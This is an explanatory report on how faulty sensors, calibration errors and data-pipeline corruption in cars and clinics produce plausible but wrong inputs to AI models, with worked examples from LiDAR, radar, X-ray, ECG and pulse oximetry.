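# Faulty sensors and data pipelines in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis: how subtle input errors degrade AI models and how they are detected

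## What is a subtle input error, and where does it come from?

A subtle input error is a wrong value that reaches an AI model in the expected format and range, so nothing on the way rejects it and the model uses it as it would a correct value. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, names unreliable sensors and storage as sources of such errors and warns of dangerous decisions in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. In a self-driving car, a perception model turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects around the car. In a hospital, a diagnostic model turns a patient's images, signals or records into a finding or a risk estimate. Both models depend on a data pipeline, which is every step between the sensor and the model: reading, compression, transmission, storage, conversion and preprocessing.

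An autonomous car relies mainly on three types of sensor. A camera records light as a grid of coloured pixels. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to estimate an object's distance, direction and speed. It works in the dark and is only slightly affected by bad weather.

Diagnostic models use data from a wider range of equipment, including X-ray machines and laboratory analysers. An electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood sugar every few minutes from a small sensor under the skin. The electronic health record is a database of a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses and drugs. Some entries come directly from instruments, and staff type the others.

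### The path of a camera frame

Light from the street passes through one or more lenses and falls on the image sensor, a chip with thousands or millions of photosensitive elements. The elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them, usually with one red, one blue and two green filters for each block of four pixels. A readout circuit turns the charge in each element into a number. The chip may then correct known defective pixels and remove some noise before it sends the numbers down a cable as a serial data stream. At the other end, an image signal processor works out the two colours that each pixel lacks, reduces the number of bits per pixel and adjusts colour and tone (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, *SoK*, 2024). It often also scales, crops or compresses the picture before the perception model receives it.

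Each of these steps can fail in its own way. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) examines the failures of each component of a vehicle camera. A lens can crack or lose focus. The image sensor can develop dead pixels or bands of parallel lines. The image signal processor can skip noise reduction or lens distortion correction. Without the distortion correction, a straight lane marking reaches the model slightly bent. Cables and memory can also introduce bit errors.

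Errors can also travel backwards along the path. The software that uses an image often sets the exposure for the next one, so an incorrect brightness value in one frame can degrade the frames after it.

### The path of a chest X-ray

X-rays that have passed through the patient strike a flat-panel detector. In the panel described in *Diagnostic imaging costs before and after digital tomosynthesis implementation in patient management*, a layer of caesium iodide turns the X-rays into light, photodiodes turn the light into electrical signals, and electronics turn each signal into one of 16,384 grey levels. The machine then applies its calibration, the stored parameters that relate raw output to real quantities. Here, calibration evens out differences across the panel. This matters because uneven shading can imitate or hide disease, according to the *ACPSEM position paper* on quality assurance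 for X-ray equipment.

The machine saves the result as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer*, the file contains the patient's identification number, the image type and the machine's settings as well as the pixels. Downstream software relies on some of these fields to interpret the pixels.

The image is then converted further before it reaches a model, often by windowing, which uses the available contrast for only part of the grey scale. A window with centre WL and width WW has a lower limit L = WL − WW/2 and an upper limit U = WL + WW/2, and every pixel outside those limits is set to the nearer one. *WindowNet* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lung window for CT scans, with centre −600 and width 1500 on the scale that CT uses for density. Everything below −1350 turns black and everything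 above 150 turns white. If the software reads the wrong centre from the file, it erases real differences in tissue but still produces a valid image.

Many pipelines also shrink images and reduce them from 12 bits to 8, which merges every sixteen neighbouring grey levels into one. This conversion discards information even when it works as intended. Wollek and colleagues trained the same network on 12-bit and 8-bit versions of images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The average AUC over fourteen labels was 0.772 with 12 bits and 0.759 with 8.

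Another DICOM field states whether low pixel values mean black or white. A script that ignores it could give the model a negative image. *Zero-shot large vision-language model prompting for automated bone identification in paleoradiology* (2026) describes a script that set 8,423 X-ray files of excavated skeletons to the convention in which bone is bright. The script also stretched each image so that its darkest pixel became 0 and its brightest 255. If no window clips the values first, a single faulty pixel can distort the result. Suppose the anatomy in a 12-bit image spans the values 0 to 2000 and one stuck pixel reads 4095. The stretch then compresses the anatomy into the range 0 to 125, and the model receives a dim but formally valid image. Some developers check for such damage. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography* describes comparing a random subset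 of the converted images with the DICOM originals.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, all of which people commonly call faults. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the resulting loss of an intended behaviour. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues apply these definitions to cameras, LiDAR and radar in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

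Suppose a LiDAR's bracket bends, leaving the sensor pointing half a degree away from its calibrated direction. The bent bracket is the fault. The error is a sideways shift in every point, which grows with distance from about 0.4 metres at 50 metres to nearly 0.9 metres at 100 metres. A failure occurs if the perception model then places a parked car in the vehicle's own lane and the vehicle brakes hard for it.

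A fault need not produce errors all the time. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard reference for this vocabulary, calls a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it, and an error latent until something detects it. The paper also notes that the chain continues from one system to the next, since the failure of one component is an external fault for whatever depends on it. For example, when a camera fails by delivering a bad picture, that failure is an external fault for the perception model that uses the picture.

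*24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a unit-conversion fault led to a wrong test result at a Chinese hospital. The patient was 38 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, and the laboratory was measuring the protein in her urine. The analyser worked in milligrams per decilitre, and the laboratory's information system multiplied each result by 0.01 to get grams per litre. When a sample exceeded the measuring range, the analyser added the letter F to the number, and the information system could not convert a number with a letter in it. This fault did not affect samples within the range. The patient's result arrived as "456.56F". A member of staff deleted the F, and the laboratory reported 456.56 grams per litre. After proper dilution, the sample measured 5.30 grams per litre.

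The physician noticed that the value made no sense and queried it. The laboratory reran the sample in the same way, got a result within 1% of the first and concluded that the two agreed. Repeating a measurement through the same faulty path reproduces the error, so agreement between the two results doesn't show that either is correct.

### Three patterns in time

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault occurs once and disappears. For example, a charged particle can flip one bit in the memory that holds a car camera's frame, or a static discharge can put a single false spike into an ECG. Neither event damages the equipment.

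An intermittent fault comes and goes. A cracked solder joint in a car's camera may lose contact only when the road is rough, and a worn ECG lead may do so only when the patient turns over. *Intermittent fault finding strategies* (Syed, Khan and colleagues, 2013) argues that these faults must be distinguished from transient ones because they are a symptom of physical decay. The disturbances are small, short and rare at first, then grow stronger, longer and more frequent until the part fails permanently. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) likewise treats intermittent faults as frequent early signs of permanent ones.

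A permanent fault, such as a dead pixel in a car's camera, stays until someone repairs it. One such fault lasted ten months at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where a chest X-ray unit received a new detector in August 2014 but ran with a calibration file that did not match it. Carver, Willis and colleagues (2018), in *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0*, traced the fault to a computer breakdown in 2007, after which the unit could no longer save new calibration files. The weekly quality test measured a contrast-to-noise ratio of 6.85 shortly before the repair and 12.91 after it. The manufacturer's minimum was 3.00, so the unit passed every time. It performed 421 chest examinations with the mismatched file before a radiologist complained about visible grid lines.

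### Why intermittent faults escape diagnosis

To diagnose a fault, a technician normally has to reproduce it. Xiao and colleagues reproduced a unit conversion fault by diluting a serum sample to four strengths. The conversion failed for the three that triggered the letter F and worked for the fourth. Avižienis and colleagues call reproducible faults like this one solid. They call others elusive, because their activation depends on a combination of temperature, timing and load that is hard to recreate. For example, a connector that opens when it is hot and shaking will work on a cool, still workbench.

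Even under the right conditions, the technician can miss the fault by chance. Suppose a connector drops out at random, once an hour on average. The chance of seeing at least one dropout in a test of T hours is 1 − e^(−T), or about 15% for a ten-minute test. A 95% chance requires a three-hour test. Syed and colleagues object to models that assume a constant rate because the rate rises as the part decays, so the fault is hardest to catch when the part is tested early in its decay. An ordinary multimeter also misses interruptions that last a fraction of a millisecond, since it registers steady or slowly changing signals.

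The result is common enough to have names in several industries. Aircraft engineers call it "no fault found", and respondents to a 2012 survey of 80 aerospace organisations, cited by Syed and colleagues, ranked intermittent faults as its leading cause. *The "Trouble Not Identified" Phenomenon in Automotive Electronics* (Thomas, Ayers and Pecht, 2002) describes the same thing in cars. An AI model makes the fault harder to trace because the input may look normal again by the time someone questions the model's answer, and the original data can't be examined unless the system kept it.

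### Obvious and subtle errors

Software can easily recognise a black frame or a missing file, but most of the camera failures that Ceccarelli and Secci list leave the camera still delivering pictures. They sort the effects of failures into "no image" and "altered image", and 27 of their 35 combinations of failure and component end in an altered image. The count doesn't show how often each failure occurs, and they found no reference data on that. Some altered images are also obvious, such as one that is entirely white.

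Whether an error is subtle depends on which checks the data goes through. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, some health-record software rejects a body temperature above 45 °C, while other software accepts any number. Neither will detect the error if a nurse types 37.2 for a patient who has 39.2. The LiDAR's half-degree rotation is subtle in the same way, because every point the sensor returns is still a possible reading.

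Wrong units can be obvious or impossible to spot from the value alone. A physician could see that the protein value of 456.56 was absurd, though the laboratory's software accepted it. If the same conversion had failed for a healthy sample of 5.3 milligrams per decilitre, the report would have read 5.3 grams per litre. That was this seriously ill patient's true value, so no limit on plausible values could have caught the error. The size of the error also depends on the test. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the factor between millimoles per litre and milligrams per decilitre as 18 for glucose and 11.312 for creatinine, a marker of kidney function.

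Computing hardware can also produce subtle errors. In silent data corruption, a processor or memory chip returns a wrong value without reporting a problem.

### Faults, conditions, populations and attacks

A pale, low-contrast camera frame can have several causes. Moisture may have settled behind the lens, which is a fault in the device. The street may be foggy while the camera works perfectly. Someone may be shining a strong light into the lens to blind it, which is an attack. Or the fleet may have moved to a city with duller light than the city where the model was trained, in which case each frame is accurate but the inputs as a whole have changed. The same kind of change occurs in a hospital when a model trained on adults begins to receive X-rays of children.

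The remedies have little in common. The faulty camera needs repair, and on the foggy street the car should slow down. A changed population may require new training data, and an attack requires a security response. Safety standards separate some of these causes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning equipment, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Research papers often don't make this distinction. Possenti and colleagues, who sort vehicle sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined ones, knowingly use "fault" for weather as well.

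This report covers accidental faults in a device or in the pipeline behind it. It also covers difficult outside conditions, because they corrupt the same data, often with the same symptoms. Population change matters mainly because it can be confused with a fault. Both population change and an ageing sensor can cause data drift, which is a change over time in the statistical make-up of a model's inputs. The report does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for the most harmful error, and evidence about accidental faults does little to show how a system would withstand that.

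## How do sensors in cars and clinics come to deliver wrong but plausible data?

Most sensors measure one thing and calculate another from it. A LiDAR times a pulse of light to calculate a distance. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, measures how much red and infrared light gets through to calculate how much oxygen the blood carries. If a fault disturbs the measurement without stopping it, the calculation still runs and produces a number in the usual format.

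Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of car cameras, LiDAR and radar into five groups by cause. Hardware faults are damage and wear inside the sensor. Environmental faults come from outside conditions such as fog, dirt or glare. Calibration faults are wrong values for the sensor's position, direction or internal geometry. Software faults arise in the sensor's processing, before the data reach the perception model. Combined faults have two or more of these causes. Possenti and colleagues also published a toolkit of 94 routines that alter recorded data to imitate the symptoms of these faults.

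| Cause | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Environmental | 13 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Combined | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The toolkit illustrates faults but does not measure how often they occur. The counts are of distinct effects the team described for each sensor, so calibration faults could be rare or common on the road. Most routines have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. The team set many of these levels by judgement and has not yet compared them with measurements from worn or damaged sensors.

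### Cameras

A cracked lens scatters light and leaves lines across the picture. A lens that has drifted out of focus softens every edge. Dust on the image sensor makes small dark spots that stay in place while the scene moves. These images can still look plausible because most of the street remains recognisable, and a working camera also produces soft or pale frames at dusk.

The error from a dead pixel spreads when the image signal processor fills in each pixel's two missing colours from the neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. In the simplest version, which averages the neighbours, a red pixel contributes to the red value of all eight pixels around it. If it sticks at its maximum, a block three pixels wide takes on a red tint. If the software then shrinks the frame to, say, a quarter of its width and height, it averages each group of sixteen pixels into one. The block becomes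 a faint smudge of at most four pixels, without the extreme value that a test for dead pixels relies on.

The processor can also fail while the lens and the image sensor work. If it skips demosaicing, as Ceccarelli and Secci describe, each pixel in the image has only a single red, green or blue value. The street is still visible under a fine checkered pattern. Incomplete noise reduction leaves grain like that in a night-time picture, and wrong colour settings add a warm or cool tint that could be mistaken for evening light. Uncorrected lens distortion, which bends straight lane markings, affects only vehicles with wide-angle cameras.

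When a camera's driver software crashes, the system may keep supplying the last good frame, which can look completely normal because every pixel in it was correct a moment ago. The toolkit imitates this fault by repeating that frame. If the picture freezes for half a second while the car is moving at 72 km/h (20 metres per second), it leaves out 10 metres of travel.

### LiDAR

A LiDAR calculates distance as d = ct/2, where t is the time a laser pulse takes to reach an object and return, and c is the speed of light. An error of one nanosecond in t therefore changes the calculated distance by 15 centimetres.

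The laser diodes in a LiDAR lose power as they age. For an object wider than the beam, the returning light weakens with the square of the distance, so a sensor that used to detect the object at 100 metres detects it only within about 71 metres once the laser is at half power. The missing points look normal because a working LiDAR also receives no echo from open sky or a very dark surface. A photodetector that loses sensitivity shortens the range in the same way and can add random points.

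Many car LiDARs scan with a stack of beams at fixed angles. If neighbouring beams are 0.3 degrees apart, they draw lines 26 centimetres apart on a target 50 metres away. When one beam fails, the rest of the point cloud is still correct, but the gap at that height doubles to 52 centimetres, and a tyre lying on the road can fit inside it.

Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues studied LiDAR failures at General Motors in *Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application*. According to Possenti and colleagues' summary of that work, some failures are sudden and others gradual. Wear in a rotating scanner reduces its scan rate, field of view and resolution. A deteriorating seal lets in dust or moisture, which scatters light inside the housing. Vibration can loosen a connector, intermittently interrupting power or data, and ageing timing circuits can drop whole frames.

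A LiDAR can also receive a pulse from another vehicle's LiDAR, which is called crosstalk. If that pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds before the true echo, the sensor places a point 15 metres too close. Stray points from crosstalk resemble echoes from rain or spray. In *A Hybrid Fault Diagnosis Method for Autonomous Driving Sensing Systems*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated crosstalk by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 3 metres to between 0.6% and 3% of the points in a frame. They also deleted 8% to 40% of the points at random to simulate a thinner scan, and narrowed the field of view to between 210 and 90 degrees. These sizes are experimental settings and, like the toolkit's severity levels, are weak evidence of what fails in traffic.

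### Radar

A radar's amplifier boosts faint echoes, and its gain can decline with age. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, so losing half the signal power shortens the detection range by only 16%, and halving the range would take a sixteenfold loss. A gradual decline is therefore easy to miss until it is advanced.

Many radars combine several antenna elements to find an object's direction. If a fraction f of the elements fails, the toolkit reduces the antenna's gain by −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, which is about 1.2 decibels when one element in eight fails. The failure also distorts the antenna's transmit and receive pattern, so the measured direction becomes less accurate even though the object still appears in the output. The evidence for amplifier and antenna failures is limited. Possenti and colleagues found fewer studies of radar hardware than of camera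 or LiDAR hardware, and the study they cite for these two faults modelled an airborne radar.

Car radars usually sit behind the bumper, so the bumper affects their measurements. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, interviewed four carmakers, four suppliers and an automotive service association for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The interviewees described bumpers that sag with age, plastic that absorbs moisture, and repair shops that add paint or wire mesh in front of the antenna. A minor collision can also knock the radar out of alignment, so that it still measures distance and speed correctly but reports every object at the wrong angle.

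A ghost target is an object that appears in the data but not on the road. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead. The radar signal travels straight to it, but some of the echo bounces off a crash barrier and covers 34 metres on the way back. The radar divides the 64-metre round trip by two and reports a second object at 32 metres, in the direction of the barrier. The ghost moves smoothly and has a believable speed because it comes from a real car's echo. This can happen with a radar that works properly, but a fault can make it worse, for example when heat warps the radar's housing and turns the beam towards the barrier, or when its software fails to suppress signals from other radars.

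### Calibration drift and clock errors

To combine data from several sensors, a vehicle needs to know where each one is and which way it points. Heat, vibration and ageing shift sensors gradually, and a collision or repair can shift them suddenly. Stowe and colleagues, citing the American Automobile Association, report that windscreen replacement, suspension repair and wheel alignment can all misalign a sensor. They also note that the car may give no warning, because the sensor still works.

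If a LiDAR's heading, or yaw, is wrong by an angle θ, an object at distance R appears shifted sideways by R tan θ. The half-degree error from the bent LiDAR bracket described earlier therefore shifts an object 50 metres away by about 0.44 metres. It also misaligns the LiDAR points with the camera image. Possenti and colleagues demonstrated their toolkit on the Boreas dataset, a public collection of driving recordings whose camera covers 81 degrees with 2,448 pixels. Near the centre of that image, half a degree is about 12 pixels, and a car 1.8 metres wide at 50 metres spans about 52, so the LiDAR points land roughly a quarter of a car's width to one side.

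A rotated point cloud looks normal because rotation preserves its shape. Cars keep their length, walls stay straight, and distances between objects do not change. Only a comparison with something outside the point cloud, such as the camera image or a map, can reveal the rotation.

Stowe and colleagues measured a similar error in a camera that reports the positions of objects. They moved it from one saloon car to another of similar size without recalibrating it. The new windscreen tilted the camera by a few degrees, and the camera's height changed by a few centimetres. As the car wove past a parked vehicle at 15 mph, the camera placed that vehicle several metres from its true position. The error was greatest at long range, and the camera also detected the vehicle later.

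Clock errors have much the same effect on moving objects. Each sensor may keep time with its own quartz crystal, and if nothing synchronises them, two crystals whose frequencies differ by 20 parts per million drift 50 milliseconds apart in about 42 minutes. Delays also cause timing errors if the software stamps each frame when it arrives instead of when the sensor recorded it, because the timestamp then includes processing and transmission time.

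A wrong timestamp causes a position error equal to the speed multiplied by the time error. If a vehicle is closing on an object at 20 metres per second, a timestamp that is wrong by 50 milliseconds misplaces the object by 20 × 0.05 = 1 metre. In a bend, a car turning at 20 degrees per second rotates by one degree in those 50 milliseconds, which shifts an object 50 metres away sideways by almost 0.9 metres. The error vanishes when the car stands still among parked cars, so a check in a garage would not reveal it.

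The toolkit simulates larger delays of one, two, four or eight frames. The camera and LiDAR in the Boreas recordings run at 10 frames per second, so their delays are 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The radar runs at 4 frames per second, so its delays are 0.25 to 2 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the distance to an object shrinks by 40 metres during the longest radar delay.

### Faults in combination

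Faults and outside conditions can amplify each other. A fine crack in a camera lens may be harmless in dry weather but let in moisture on a cold morning. The crack and the condensation then both scatter light, and the picture clears when the lens dries.

A worn LiDAR in fog is another example. In the toolkit's fog model, the returning light weakens by a factor of exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object and σ describes the density of the fog. Visibility is V = 3.912/σ, so at a visibility of 200 metres, σ is about 0.02 per metre, and an echo from 50 metres away keeps only 14% of its clear-air strength. If the laser has also lost half its power, the echo falls to 7% of what a healthy laser would get in clear air. Technicians might blame the fog for all the missing points. Possenti and colleagues warn that detectors designed for single faults can miss combined faults because the symptoms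 resemble ordinary variation in the scene. They inferred these combinations from the single faults and did not observe them in a fleet.

### What the NHTSA study measured

Stowe and colleagues also tested how long-term dirt, damage and poor repairs affect real sensors. They built panels that imitated each problem, usually at three levels of severity, and placed them in front of the sensors. Sandblasted acrylic imitated a pitted and scratched cover, and silicone sealant imitated tree sap. The radar panels carried materials such as spruce needles, a substitute for road tar, or the filler and mesh of a bad bumper repair.

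The team mounted two cameras, five radars and four LiDARs on a test car and used them to record a second car, whose location it knew from precise satellite positioning. In some runs, the test car approached the second car and then fell back. In others, it wove past the second car, which was parked.

After the strongest sandblasting, a LiDAR with 128 beams returned 62 points from a target car 13 metres away, down from 2,050. The average strength of the echoes fell from 24.1 to 4.9 on the sensor's scale. The 62 points are still a valid measurement. If the number of points falls with the square of the distance, a healthy sensor would return about as many from the same car at 75 metres.

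Heavier contamination did not always do more harm. Another LiDAR returned 495 points from the target with no panel in the way, and 428, 454 and 303 through light, medium and heavy sealant. One radar tracked the target better through the thickest layer of filler and mesh than through the thinner ones. Stowe and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the thick layer may have blocked weak stray echoes and left only the strongest, which most likely came from the car.

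The radar panels changed the strength of the echoes more than they changed the car's measured position. Behind a medium layer of filler and mesh, one radar's average echo strength fell by about 12 decibels, a factor of roughly 16. Behind a light layer of spruce needles, the same reading rose by about 14 decibels. Echo strength can vary widely with the angle of the target, so neither value is impossible. Most of the optical panels left the camera's maximum detection distance unchanged. Shellac was the main exception. In three of the four manoeuvres, the camera failed to report the car at any of the three shellac strengths.

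The team then covered the radars of three production cars with panels and drove each car towards a soft dummy car at 25 mph. In one car, the collision warning and automatic braking failed with 6 of the 14 panels tested, while in the other two they worked with every panel. The diagnostics in the car that had failed reported a fault only after about three runs, or 15 minutes, with the team's strongest steel-filled epoxy panel. One of the other two cars issued warnings during the tests, and the third never did.

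These results show that a partly blocked sensor can deliver data that looks usable, and that cars differ greatly in how they respond to it. The size of each effect is less certain, partly because the team made only one run per panel in the lane tests. Even without a panel, two of the radars did not track the parked car until it was within 40 metres during the weaving runs, and one production car missed the dashed left lane line about 60% of the time. The panels also imitated lasting damage, so the team did not directly test faults that come and go.

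### Medical images

A scanner combines many measurements into one picture, a method that works properly only if the patient keeps still. An MRI scan can take several minutes, and each measurement contributes to the whole image. If the patient breathes or shifts between measurements, faint copies of the moving part appear elsewhere in the picture. A CT scan is much faster, but the heart still moves during it. If the scan is not timed to the heartbeat, the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, can appear double, and the second edge resembles a tear in the vessel. In both cases the scanner is working normally, and the images have the correct size and grey levels.

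Detector defects look different in different machines. In an ordinary X-ray panel, the software keeps a map of known dead pixels and fills them in from their neighbours. A pixel that fails after the map was last updated appears as a dot in the image. In most CT scanners, the detector rotates around the patient, so each element always measures rays that pass at the same distance from the centre of rotation. If one element reads slightly high, its error forms a ring in the image. A complete ring is easy to recognise, but close to the centre it shrinks to a small spot, which a reader or a model could mistake for a lesion.

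A calibration error changes every pixel without leaving a pattern. CT expresses how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays in Hounsfield units, HU = 1000 × (μ − μw)/μw, where μ is the absorption of the tissue and μw that of water. Water is therefore 0 and air about −1000. If the scanner's stored value for water is 1% too high, a growth in the adrenal gland with a true value of 15 reads about 5. Radiologists commonly treat a uniform adrenal growth of 10 or less on a scan without contrast dye as benign, so this 1% error could cause the growth to be mistaken for a benign one. The image looks the same because every organ has shifted by a similar amount.

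The mismatched calibration file at MD Anderson at least left grid lines. A smooth shift would have given the radiologist nothing to see.

### Swapped and loose ECG electrodes

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six on the chest. The machine calculates three of its traces, or leads, from the voltages at the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL):

I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA, III = LL − LA.

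If someone swaps the two arm electrodes of an ECG, lead I turns upside down and leads II and III trade places. The recording then resembles that of a person whose heart lies on the right side of the chest. The six chest leads stay the same because the machine measures them against the average of the three limb voltages, which the swap does not change. An expert can notice that the chest leads do not fit the limb leads.

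Software can't detect the swap by checking whether the leads add up. In a correct recording, lead II equals lead I plus lead III. After the swap, the new lead I is −I, the new lead III is the old II, and their sum is II − I. This equals the old III, which the machine now records as lead II. The recording passes the check because all three leads still come from the same three voltages, under the wrong names.

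Swapping the left arm and left leg electrodes is harder still to spot. The swap exchanges leads I and II and inverts lead III. Leads I and II look alike in many people, and lead III varies so much between healthy people that an inverted one attracts little attention. The result can pass for a normal ECG, although the swap may have created or hidden signs of a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart.

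A loose electrode produces an intermittent fault. As the contact between gel and skin changes, the voltage drifts or jumps, and the wires pick up more interference from the mains. When the patient lies still, the trace recovers. Movement can also make the trace resemble that of a specific disease. A tremor that shakes the arm five times a second adds 300 small waves a minute, close to the rate of atrial flutter, a rhythm disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat too fast. The true heartbeat is still present in the trace, but a model that detects rapid regular waves will also detect those from the tremor.

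### Optical pulse sensors

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or an earlobe. Each heartbeat pushes in more blood, so a small part of the signal pulses while the rest stays constant. Blood that carries more oxygen absorbs less red light and slightly more infrared light. The device divides the pulsing part by the constant part for each colour and takes the ratio of the two results:

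R = (pulsing red / constant red) / (pulsing infrared / constant infrared).

It then looks up the oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, in a stored calibration table. A common textbook approximation of this table is 110 − 25R. If a healthy patient's signal pulses by 1% in red and 2% in infrared, R is 0.5 and the reading is 97.5%.

Now suppose the clip sits loosely and shifts a little whenever the hand moves, which changes both colours together. If this adds 2 percentage points to each pulsing part, they become 3% and 4%, R rises to 0.75, and the reading falls to about 91%, a believable value for a patient with lung disease. As the disturbance grows, it outweighs the true pulse, so R approaches 1 and the reading approaches 85%.

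The same fault can hide an emergency. If a patient's true saturation is 70% (R = 1.6), a strong disturbance pulls the reading up towards 85%. A limit on plausible values would not catch the error, because both the false and the true readings occur in real patients. The shape of the pulse wave gives a better clue, but many records keep only the final percentage.

### Pressure on a glucose sensor

A continuous glucose monitor measures sugar in the fluid between the cells under the skin, not in the blood. Blood normally replaces the glucose that the tissue uses. When a person lies on the sensor, the pressure reduces local blood flow while the cells go on using glucose. This causes what clinicians call a compression low, in which the glucose level falls around the sensor but stays the same in the rest of the body.

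The sensor may measure the fluid beneath it correctly, so its electronics detect no error, even though the reading is a wrong estimate of the person's blood sugar. A drop from 110 to 60 milligrams per decilitre at three in the morning looks plausible because people who take insulin can have real low blood sugar at night, and 60 is well within the sensor's range. The main clue is that the reading climbs back when the person turns over, faster than a meal or the body's own response would usually raise it. Software that has to act during the drop cannot use that clue. Manufacturing faults can also cause false lows, as in the recall described in a later section.

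### How often sensors fail in the field

Published research on vehicles describes how sensors fail far better than how often they fail. Stowe and colleagues looked for research on the reliability of driver assistance sensors after sale and found no robust work on requirements or measurements. Chang and colleagues state that LiDAR fails more often than cameras and radar, but this comparison gives no failure rate. Lee and Lee (2023), in *A study on self-diagnosis/prediction technology for LIDAR sensor of autonomous vehicles*, analysed how LiDAR fails using an accelerated degradation test, which compresses years of stress into a short time. To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers would need to know how much heat, moisture and vibration real vehicles experience.

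A sensor's design life is a poor substitute for its failure rate. Stowe and colleagues cite one supplier's data sheet that gives some long-range radars an expected life of 10,000 hours or 10 years. The average car or light truck in the United States was 12.1 years old in 2021, so many radars may stay in use past their expected life. These figures do not show how many radars then become inaccurate or how many fail only on rough roads. Repair records could provide some of this information, but they would miss intermittent faults that a workshop could not reproduce.

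In clinics, some errors are easier to count. Specialists can reread a sample of ECGs and look for swapped electrodes, and a department can count the scans it repeats because a patient moved. Both methods depend on someone recognising the error. A finger clip that slips for ten seconds, or a lead that loses contact when a patient turns over, may leave only a few odd values in the record. The fault at MD Anderson and the unit-conversion fault at the Chinese hospital are well documented, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such faults occur.

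A rate also needs a clear unit. If an X-ray machine develops one fault in ten years and the fault lasts ten months, as it did in Houston, that is one fault per decade, but it affects about 8% of the machine's images, assuming a steady workload. If a car camera's connector drops out for half a second every hour, the car has a fault on almost every long trip, yet at 10 frames per second only 5 frames in 36,000 are wrong. A diagnostic model's average accuracy depends mostly on the share of bad images, but for the car it matters more whether those five frames occur while a pedestrian is crossing.

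## How do storage, transmission and processing corrupt inputs, and what do integrity checks catch?

A correct sensor reading still passes through memory, cables, processors, files and databases before it reaches the model. Hardware along the way can change the value, and software can deliver the right value late, twice, in the wrong unit or not at all. Integrity checks test whether data arrived complete, unchanged, in order and on time. They catch some of these errors very reliably but miss others completely.

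### Flipped bits

A charged particle, a weak memory cell or electrical noise on a cable can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Flipping bit k of a whole number, counting from bit 0, changes its value by 2^k. CT software usually stores each pixel in 16 bits. Flipping bit 0 changes the pixel by 1 Hounsfield unit, which is lost in the image noise. Flipping bit 14 changes it by 16,384, far outside the normal CT scale. A range check would catch that if it runs before windowing turns the pixel into ordinary white or black. Flipping bit 5 changes a liver pixel from 60 to 28. Healthy liver is close to 60, and an average below about 40 suggests fatty liver disease, so both values are plausible.

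Models mostly calculate with floating-point numbers. The common 32-bit format has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits E that set the scale, and 23 fraction bits F that set the digits. The value is (−1)^s × 2^(E−127) × (1 + F/2^23). The effect of a flip depends on the bit and on the number it hits:

| Flipped bit | 1.0 becomes | 4.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 1.0000001 | 4.0000005 |
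| Highest fraction bit | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Highest exponent bit | infinity | about 10^−38 |
| Sign bit | −1.0 | −4.0 |

Suppose the 4.0 is a patient's blood potassium in millimoles per litre, a normal result. A change in the lowest bit is harmless, and software can reject a value that is negative, infinite or practically zero. But 6.0 and 2.0 are levels that occur in real patients and can disturb the heart's rhythm. Errors of this size matter most because they can change a model's answer while still passing as real readings.

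Silent errors also seem to be common. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. They ran 63 small test programs and compared each output with that of a fault-free chip. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, meaning a wrong output with no error reported, and 28,000 ended in a hang or a detected error. Of some 600 million wrong values, 50.68% had turned into zero, 48.31% were other valid numbers, and 1.01% were infinite or "not a number", the code for an invalid result. The exponent bits, which set a number's scale, flipped least often, so enormous errors were rare.

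Programmers often check for infinite and invalid values. That check would miss about 99% of these errors, although a single hit can be enough to expose a faulty chip. Zeros can also pass as real data, since 0 means water in a CT scan and black in a camera frame. The wrong values often recurred at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, so a fault like this could corrupt pixels throughout an image rather than just one. These shares may not hold for other chips or programs. For example, the share of zeros was high partly because the output memory started out filled with zeros.

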